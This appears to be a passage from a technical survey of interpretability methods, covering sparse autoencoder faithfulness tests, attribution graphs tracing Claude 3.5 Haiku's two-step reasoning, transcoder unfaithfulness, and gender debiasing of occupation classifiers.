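For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms add up to about 7.2 bits, far below the 16.97 bits for uniform guessing. Layer 16 narrowly fails at 17.05 bits, and layers 4, 8 and 12 fail by more. No amount of further test data would make these layers pass. Depth made much less difference in GPT-2. The method kept only the 64 strongest features at a time, regardless of the rule used to train the autoencoder, which may have worsened the results for some dictionaries.

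Uniform guessing is a very weak baseline, since the original model's loss is about 5.3 bits. Layer 20 receives a certificate even though the model with the reconstruction agrees with the original on the most likely next word only 36% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. An explanation of the reconstruction at layer 20 would often explain predictions the original model did not make.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate applies to the predictions as a whole, not to what any single feature means or causes. A dictionary with nearly random directions could in principle qualify for one if it reconstructed well enough.

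### Random concepts as a test of the tests

Korznikov and colleagues used random dictionaries to test the scores. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) did something similar for image classifiers. A concept-based explanation consists of a few concepts, each a direction in the network's activations, and the importance of each concept for each class. Measuring its faithfulness requires computing the classifier's output from the explanation and comparing the result with the actual output.

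Kumar and Ahuja tested measures of faithfulness on an explanation that was perfect by construction, because it copied the weights of the classifier's last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts too. A sound measure should give worse results at each step. One earlier measure gave a perfect score even with random importances, because it never used them. Another reproduced 9% of the classifier's decisions from the perfect explanation and 97.6% from the fully random one. This measure trains a neural network to turn concepts back into activations, so its score partly reflects what that network can learn.

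Their own measure uses only a weighted sum. The predicted score for a class is

Σ (importance of concept k for the class) × (strength of concept k in the image)

A reader could do this calculation by hand, so an explanation does not score better for containing information that only a further network could extract. The measure then compares the full set of class probabilities. The error was 0 with the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances, and 0.883 with everything random.

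On object photographs, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest error of seven methods, at 0.195. The others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. An error of 0.195 means that the explanation assigns about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. Its top class still matched the network's 99.2% of the time, so comparing only the top classes would have missed most of this error.

This is evidence for sparse autoencoders over other learned concepts, from a measure that random explanations fail. But it covers only the last layer of an image classifier, where the true computation is a weighted sum. Earlier layers, where most research on language models is done, would need a different measure.

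### Concepts nobody listed in advance

Sparse probing and causal editing begin with concepts researchers already know. It is unsurprising that a classifier trained on labelled examples of one such concept does as well as a dictionary that was not trained for any particular concept. The defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for or label. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) for this use. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out benefits on other tasks, and they mention earlier successes, including one in which autoencoder features exposed unwanted preferences in a model that scores answers.

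This defence seems right about what the tests measure, but it doesn't fully answer them. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried exploratory uses, such as finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns in a dataset, and got similar results with simpler methods. A dictionary kept near random directions also produced labels that sounded just as meaningful, including one for expressions about future events and deadlines. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the model has a matching part.

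That may not matter much for discovery. Suppose a feature labelled "deadlines" often activates before a model gives a careless answer. A tester can add deadlines to the prompts or delete them, then count the careless answers. This tests the finding directly on the input words, so the result doesn't depend on which dictionary suggested it. Trained dictionaries would be more useful for discovery if their suggestions passed such tests more often than those from the handicapped versions, but Korznikov and colleagues did not make that comparison.

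## A two-step question traced by words and by internal features

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They asked whether the model had memorized the answer or taken the two steps a person probably would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Because "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt, a list of the prompt's words can't include the middle step, but a list of the model's internal features might.

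### What the words show

Anyone who can query the model can test which words matter by changing them. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should change the answer to "Sacramento", and the features that Lindsey and colleagues traced for that prompt did lead to that answer. Replacing "capital" with "largest city" should give "Houston", and dropping "Fact:" should make little difference. Other deletions are harder to interpret. Without "the state containing", the prompt becomes a request for the capital of Dallas, which doesn't have one, so a new answer wouldn't show how the deleted words contributed to the original answer.

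Tests like these would probably pick out "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but they can't show how the model combines them. For example, a lookup program stores a state capital for every city, while a two-step program stores a state for every city and a capital for every state.

| Change | Lookup program | Two-step program |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | Austin |
| "Dallas" becomes "Houston" | Austin | Austin |
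| "Dallas" becomes "Oakland" | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| The prompt stays the same, but the stored state becomes California | No stored state to change | Sacramento |

Both programs give the same answer for every city, so swapping cities cannot distinguish them. But if Texas moved its capital, the two-step program would need only one correction, while the lookup program would need one for every Texan city.

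A tester could add a sentence to the prompt saying that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, then see whether the model answers "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If it did, the model would be able to connect Dallas to Texas when the prompt mentions Texas, but it might still use a memorized answer when the prompt doesn't.

### Transcoders and error terms

Researchers looking for the middle step need readable units inside the model and a way to trace how those units affect one another. A sparse autoencoder supplies units for the activations at one point but doesn't describe what the next layer does with them. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

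Each layer of a language model usually has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. If x is the input at layer ℓ, the features there have activations

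a_ℓ = f(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ · a₁ + D₂→ℓ · a₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

E and D are fitted weights, and f sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes prediction errors and active features, much as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each position.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model that can run on its own. Ameisen and colleagues found that the best one predicted the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original model in 50% of cases. They measured this on a small 18-layer research model, not on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used only cases in which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. This excludes the easiest predictions, so agreement on ordinary text may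 be higher.

A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore adds an error term at every layer and position, which is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The team also fixes the attention patterns and the scaling of activations at their values for that prompt.

The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, but only because the error terms force it to. If a change to the prompt raises the true output to 13 and the transcoder's prediction to 9, the corrected model gives 11, because the error term stays at 2. Matching the original on one prompt therefore does not show whether the two would respond alike to a change.

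### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph records how the parts of this corrected model affect one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

activation of s × weight from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight on a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the connection contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from its incoming connections, some of which may be negative. Error terms have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches an error term can't be traced further back.

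Even short prompts can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove those that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers their measure of how much the graph explains by about 20%. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on completeness, which measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features and tokens rather than errors or removed nodes. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups.

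In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then lead to features that promote the word "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

This account is more informative than "capital, state, Dallas", but so far it describes only the corrected replacement model. To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works this way, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model.

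### Putting California in place of Texas

The researchers first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other states' capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital directly, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

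Then they tested the middle step directly by suppressing the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activating the "California" features taken from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. Features for places other than US states could also redirect the answer, but some had to be activated more strongly.

The swap is good evidence that the model represents the state internally and uses it to choose a capital, since a pure lookup program has no such representation to replace. But the swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas. Suppose that "Austin" gets 3 points of support directly from Dallas and 2 through Texas. Replacing Texas with California at normal strength would give "Sacramento" only 2 points, so the answer would stay "Austin". At double strength, "Sacramento" would get 4 points and become the answer,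 even though the original answer relied mostly on the direct path from Dallas.

Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well beyond their usual activations, or to negative values, to change an answer. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a normal-sized change is too weak. That is plausible, but it also means that a successful swap can't show that the features have the same effect at their usual activations.

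Some of the other effects in these experiments are close to guaranteed. With attention fixed, the weights that the team used to draw the graph also determine the direct effect of one feature on another. A drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may therefore add little evidence, depending on the layers involved. Effects further along the path, especially on the model's answer, are more informative because the original model's layers produce them.

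In one poem, the middle step is a word the model has not yet written. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Changes to the planned word's features affected the final word only when made at the line break. A list of the prompt's words could identify "grab it" as the source of the rhyme, but it couldn't show that the model had chosen an ending in advance. The team found features for planned words in about half the poems it studied.

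### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas and poem examples are successes that the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement of usefulness, so it isn't comparable with the 50% agreement between models. Even for those prompts, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

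Ameisen and colleagues also tested more generally whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on the features it influences. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 means identical rankings. This supports using the graphs to choose which features to investigate.

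A harder test made the same change to the corrected replacement model and the original model, then compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity between these changes was about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the replacement model predicted the size of the change less accurately than its direction. A path through many layers is therefore much less certain than any single link.

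The method can't fully explain the model's answers to some prompts because the important step happens in attention. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word is "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct, because that step was hidden in the fixed attention patterns. On these two prompts, a list of influential words could be at least as informative as the graph.

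Error terms can also hide the important step. One prompt asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The error terms at least showed where the explanation was incomplete, whereas a list of named inputs has no entry for what it leaves unexplained.

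Active features may also be too specific to match the concept a researcher has in mind. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Grouping several features under a label like "say 'during'" avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which features belong together.

Addition gives a rare chance to check the feature labels. With numbers from 0 to 99 there are only 10,000 possible addition problems, so the researchers could record a feature's activation on every one. This exposed mistakes in labels based on samples of text. For example, they had labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it represents adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

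The interventions on addition changed the last digit, as the graph predicted, but the graph didn't reliably predict which digit would result. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

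### Benchmarks and replications

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models. It is needed because case studies chosen by a method's inventors can't show how the method compares with others. The benchmark has four tasks, including arithmetic and science questions, and public leaderboards with a private test set. In one task, a model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

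Part of the benchmark tests how well methods find the circuit behind a behaviour. Let m measure how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. The score compares the circuit C with the full model N and with a version ∅ in which all the parts have been disabled:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

If the full model scores 6, the disabled model 1 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 0.6. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that lower the answer's score. Such a circuit performs the task better than the full model but describes the model less accurately. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two results over a range of circuit sizes, one that is higher when the circuit performs better and one that measures how far its faithfulness is from 1. Methods that estimate each part's effect, or that learn which parts to keep, did best.

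The rest of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. In the Dallas example, that quantity would be the state. A method would have to find the part of the activations that changes the answer to "Sacramento" when copied from a run on the Oakland prompt into a run on the Dallas prompt. This resembles the Texas swap, but it uses values the model computed in another run instead of boosted ones.

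Sparse autoencoder features did no better on this test than the model's individual neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations from examples of successful swaps, did best. Those directions are learned features too, so the results favour features fitted to a specified quantity over features trained to reconstruct all the activations. They don't favour raw neurons over learned features in general. The benchmark also doesn't directly test the cross-layer transcoders behind the Dallas graph.

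Researchers can use DAS to look for a state only after proposing that the model represents it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming such a hypothesis is often the hardest part and that simpler methods may be enough to test it. Their poem results support this to some extent, since they had expected the model to improvise its rhymes. It would be reasonable to use a graph to find a candidate step, then test it with DAS or another method that doesn't depend on the same transcoder.

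In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tested how much of a model's behaviour a short list of transcoder features preserves. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and the same kind of faithfulness score. The table gives their best method's average score and its standard deviation across prompts.

| Feature activations kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
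|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.34 ± 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.35 ± 0.15 | 0.40 ± 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.43 ± 0.16 | 0.55 ± 0.46 |

Even 200 feature activations, already a lot to read, preserved only about half of the models' preference for the correct name. The results for Gemma also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any single prompt. Some features had little effect alone but mattered in combination.

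Outsiders can't repeat the Dallas interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, but they can run similar tests on open models. The public package *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs, including error terms, for models that have suitable transcoders, and lets users change the features. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have worked on replications and extensions. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies the method to prompts in which a model must complete a date range with a later year. Earlier research had partly worked out how GPT-2 does this, so the graphs can be compared with an independent account.

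Repeating the work still takes far more computing time than changing a word in a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a high-end AI chip, would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

### A unit that memorizes one input

A transcoder can predict a layer's output perfectly and still compute it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that replaces each input by its absolute value. The layer uses two units for each input:

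|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each input is usually either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Without repeated examples, a transcoder learns almost exactly these units.

Now let one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), occur repeatedly. The true layer handles it with three active units, one for each input equal to 1. A transcoder can do the same with a single unit that responds to the whole pattern:

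output = p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum at p is 3, so the unit's activation is 1 and its output is exactly p. The unit has zero activation whenever the three inputs add up to 2 or less, so it doesn't interfere with most other examples. Using it reduces the number of active units from three to one, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

The prediction remains exact only if the ordinary units for the first three inputs are inactive at p. In Olah's experiment, these units shifted during training so that they no longer responded to p, which made up only 5% of the data. More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made memorization more likely.

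The true layer has no special unit for p, so the explanation is wrong even though the output is right. The transcoder's error at p is zero, so the error term doesn't reveal the problem, but changing an input does. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the true output becomes (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorizing unit gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

The derivatives (rates of change) at p show the same difference. The table leaves out inputs that are zero at p because the absolute value has a corner at zero, so it has no derivative there.

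| Input that changes | Rates of change of y₁, y₂, y₃ in the true layer | Rates with the memorizing unit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the true layer, each output depends only on its own input, so the table of derivatives is diagonal. The memorizing unit makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would therefore show x₁ contributing to y₂, which it does not do in the true layer.

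This resembles the feature selectors that predicted a diagnosis from a code, because good predictions on the training data hide the wrong reason behind them. In a language model, the repeated example could be a common sentence or a standard licence text. If the original model also memorized that text, a feature that memorizes it would be faithful. The original model has to be tested to find out whether it memorized the text or only the feature did.

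### Matching the derivatives

Olah proposes adding a term to the transcoder's training objective that penalizes differences between its derivatives and the original layer's. If J is the table of derivatives, also called the Jacobian, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between entries:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In the example above, the six entries off the diagonal each differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. The ordinary units have a penalty of zero. Changing the memorizing unit's λ can't remove the difference. Its penalty is

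3(1 − λ)² + 6λ²

which reaches its minimum of 2 at λ = 1/3. The new term therefore gives training a reason to prefer the ordinary units, if it has enough weight to outweigh the gain in sparsity.

Computing every derivative in a large model would take a lot of computation. A faster version changes the inputs in a random direction v and compares only the resulting changes in output. Averaged over many directions, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. For v = (1, 0, 0), the true layer's output changes in the direction (1, 0, 0) and the memorizing unit's output changes in the direction (1, 1, 1), so the squared difference is 2.

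Adding the penalty removed the memorizing unit in the toy experiment, but the ordinary units for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah stresses that the note is informal and very preliminary, and it includes no test of the penalty on a language model.

A transcoder might also learn to correct its derivatives artificially, by adding units with large weights that are only just active and so add little to the sparsity penalty. An exact match to the network's derivatives may not be desirable anyway. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, its derivatives will include small side effects from those other roles. Copying these side effects would make the transcoder harder to read without describing anything the network uses.

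Derivative matching tests behavioural faithfulness one layer at a time. It checks whether the transcoder's output would respond to small changes as the layer's does. This rules out many false accounts of the steps between layers, but different sets of units within a layer can still have identical derivatives. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − x also equals |x| for every x, so it has the same derivatives as the two original units.

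### Skipping the middle step

An ordinary transcoder must reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input, which limits the errors it can make. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a small logical network with known steps to show that these transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The output stays correct, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

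A simplified version of the Dallas question shows why training can favour this. Suppose one layer of a model computes "Texas" and a later layer uses it to compute "Austin". A faithful transcoder would need two active features, one for each layer. But a single early feature that responds to "Dallas" and "capital" together could write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. Both outputs would be correct, but the graph would show "Austin" coming directly from the prompt.

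The single feature also incurs a smaller penalty. Ameisen and colleagues base a feature's penalty on the combined length of everything it writes. If it writes with strength 1 to each of two layers, that length is √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features have a total length of 2. Because the penalty levels off for strong features, the reduction can be even larger, up to half.

Ameisen and colleagues give a real example of a transcoder merging steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven successive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is shorter and easier to read, and much of what it leaves out is repetition. But in the longer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model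 does this too, the shorter graph omits this interaction.

The 2026 paper on unfaithful circuits adds preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder can suggest very different mechanisms for the same behaviour in real language models. Nobody knows the true mechanism in those cases, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which kind is wrong.

A transcoder's bias towards skipping steps would tend to hide "Texas", so the bias can't easily explain why that step appears in the Dallas graph, and the swap to California gives separate evidence that the model uses it. The graph's direct connection from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a transcoder that skips steps could produce one even if the model had no shortcut. To test for the shortcut, researchers could remove the Texas information from the original model and check whether it still gave "Austin" a higher probability than other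 capitals. If it did, that would suggest a shortcut, but only if they had removed all of that information, including whatever the transcoder had missed.

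## Gender in occupation classifiers, removed as words or as internal features

Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside a language model changed its answer to one prompt. Using an explanation to repair a model's behaviour on unexamined cases is harder. Researchers have tried this on classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a short biography and rely partly on the person's gender. Some deleted gendered words from the biographies, while others switched off gender-related features inside the model.

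### Deleting names and pronouns

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English web biographies covering 28 occupations. Each opened with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The classifiers had to predict the occupation from the rest of the text. The team inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which limited the study to men and women.

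They trained three kinds of classifier. The simplest was a logistic regression on which words occur. The second used averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is typically used, and the third was a neural network. They trained one version of each on the full text and another on the text with the person's first name and 11 gendered words (such as "she", "his" and "mrs") removed.

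For each occupation, the team measured the gap

P(correct | woman in the occupation) − P(correct | man in the occupation)

Given the full text, the word-based classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would therefore see an even smaller share of women than the data contains.

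To isolate the effect of the gendered words, the team removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gendered words for their opposites. This changed 5.5% of predictions for the word-based classifier, 12.2% for the classifier using word vectors and 4.6% for the neural network.

Training without the gendered words narrowed the gaps, though some remained very large, and left overall accuracy roughly the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues chart the gaps by occupation but don't give an average reduction. They report that the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-based classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 with word vectors, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the network. The classifiers therefore still tended to do better on whichever gender was more common in an occupation. These correlations don't measure how far the gaps shrank,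 since halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Words that stand in for gender

The team then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the shortened biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation alone couldn't predict gender. Accuracy was 65.5% for the word-based classifier and 68.2% for the neural network, compared with 50% for guessing.

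The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Such words are proxies, meaning that they carry some of the same information as the deleted words. Each may reveal little alone. Suppose half the biographies are of women, and a word occurs in 12% of women's biographies and 4% of men's. Guessing "woman" when the word appears and "man" otherwise would be right 54% of the time. With ten such words that occur independently, guessing "woman" when at least one appears and "man" otherwise would be right 69% of the time.

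De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deleting every word that correlates with gender is not feasible. It could also remove information about the job, since men and women may have different specialities within an occupation, and "women" in a professor's biography may describe her field of research. They compare their deletions to the curtain that orchestras use for blind auditions. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

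Proxies for gender can exist without an occupation classifier using them. As evidence that the classifier does use them, the team reports that the network trained without gendered words gave more attention to "women" than the network trained on the full text. Attention weights are doubtful evidence of what a model uses, as Jacovi and Goldberg noted. A more direct test would replace "women" in the biographies and count the predictions that change.

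Deleting a word from the training data may not make a model ignore that word. On biographies that contained "she", the network trained without the word gave more attention weight to it than the network trained with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word vectors, which already contained information about "she" from other text.

### Switching off features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by training classifiers only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly and the labels didn't favor either cue. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

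Their method, SHIFT, works on a classifier that reads a language model's activations:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the occupation.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

The first step is to predict each feature's effect from the model's gradient, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues. The team averages the gradient over ten steps as the feature's activation goes from its normal value to zero, because a single gradient underestimates some effects in the model's early layers.

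They applied SHIFT to two language models, and judged 55 of 67 influential features irrelevant to the occupation in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50. "Worst group" is the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

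| Method | Pythia: occupation | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: occupation | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
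| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The two rows below the concept bottleneck show the results of switching off the neurons or features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. SHIFT doesn't use that set. The classifier in the last row can learn to predict occupation without relying on gender, because its training data separate the two.

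The two accuracies reveal how the original classifiers behaved. For male professors and female nurses, a correct occupation also matches the gender. For the other two groups, a correct occupation contradicts it. If occupation accuracy is c in the groups that resemble the training data and d in the other two, then

occupation accuracy = (c + d)/2

gender accuracy = (c + 1 − d)/2

The original Pythia classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. With SHIFT and retraining, those figures were 95.1% and 91.1%.

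A gender score near 50 isn't enough on its own, because random guessing would also produce it. Without retraining, SHIFT lowered Gemma's gender score to 51.5 but left accuracy in the worst group at 50%. Retraining restored the accuracy without bringing back much of the bias, even though the training data still linked gender perfectly to occupation.

The choice of features mattered, since switching off random ones had almost no effect. Features chosen by a person worked better than automatically chosen ones for Pythia and slightly worse for Gemma. The team also tried to have people judge single neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Automatically chosen neurons did poorly because those that carried information about gender also carried information about occupation. So learned features worked better than neurons for this repair. The concept bottleneck also uses learned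 quantities, and for Gemma it beat SHIFT until the team retrained the classifier.

Only three of Gemma's 46 influential features stayed on, yet the retrained classifier was 95% accurate. It probably used parts of the model other than those 46 features. If so, the original list of features no longer explains the classifier.

### Reading the texts behind a feature

Marks and colleagues judged the features on Neuronpedia, a website showing the texts that activate each feature most strongly. They could also see which output words a feature promoted. If the highlighted words are "she" and women's names, a person will conclude that the feature concerns gender. So people check this internal explanation largely by reading original inputs. Other sparse autoencoder research also uses original inputs to label features.

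The judgement was probably easy in many cases, because the Pythia list contains many features that detect gendered pronouns or names, and a few that respond to nursing or to science and academia. But the examples come from a large general collection of text, and a feature may behave differently in biographies. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on "she" and strength 2 on "patients". Its strongest examples will all contain "she", so a person will label it "gender" and switch it off. In a male nurse's biography that mentions patients five times, the feature would have contributed as much in total as one "she", all of it related to his job.

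The opposite mistake, keeping a feature that detects gender, would leave the bias in place. A feature that responds to nursing in general text might also respond to women's names in biographies. The best way to check would be to test it on male nurses and female professors, but the biased training data contain neither. Someone reading those data could still tell a feature for "she" from one for "nurse" by the highlighted words, but this would be much harder for a feature that is active across whole sentences.

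Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently. Their results don't depend on the labels being right, because they measured the effect of the repair on a balanced set, but someone with only the biased data would have to trust the labels.

### Deleting the same words from the same data

The results of the two studies are not directly comparable because the data, models and measures differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 28 occupations in their natural proportions, while Marks and colleagues used two in which gender and occupation coincided. The 65.5% in the first study comes from a new classifier trained to find gender in the text. The 52.0% for Pythia in the second is how often an occupation classifier's answers match gender. A classifier can score 50% on that measure while its inputs still reveal gender to another classifier, so the lower figure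 doesn't show that SHIFT removed more information.

The online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeats the professor and nurse experiment on Pythia-70M but deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data. The table compares the results with those for SHIFT. "Layer" is the layer whose activations the classifier takes as input.

| Change | Layer | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
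|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 features off | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 features at the embedding layer off | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 features off | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5 | Not given |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The embedding layer turns each token into numbers before the model combines it with neighbouring tokens, so features in that layer can respond only to individual tokens. Ten of these features accounted for most of SHIFT's effect. The most useful internal features in this task were therefore close to original inputs.

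Word deletion matched retrained SHIFT only when the classifier used layer 1. At layer 4, word deletion reached 86.5% and retrained SHIFT reached 93.1%. Later layers may combine proxies such as "husband" into a stronger gender signal, but the post doesn't test this. The task hardly needs a language model, since in a test with another model, a classifier that used only the averaged embeddings reached 92.7% after training on the biased data without gendered words.

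The proxies that De-Arteaga and colleagues found seem to have done little harm here, perhaps because nurses and professors are easy to tell apart by their work. They might matter more for physicians and surgeons, whose biographies are more similar.

The post concludes that the biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Someone must already suspect that gender is the problem to delete gendered words, whereas SHIFT could expose a cue nobody had anticipated. But Marks and colleagues chose the cue themselves, so their experiment wasn't a blind test of this ability. A word-based method would probably have found the cue too, since a logistic regression trained on the same biographies should give large weights to "he" and "she". LIME similarly revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". As a harder test, the post suggests improving a classifier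 that detects deception, where deleting a few words is unlikely to be enough.

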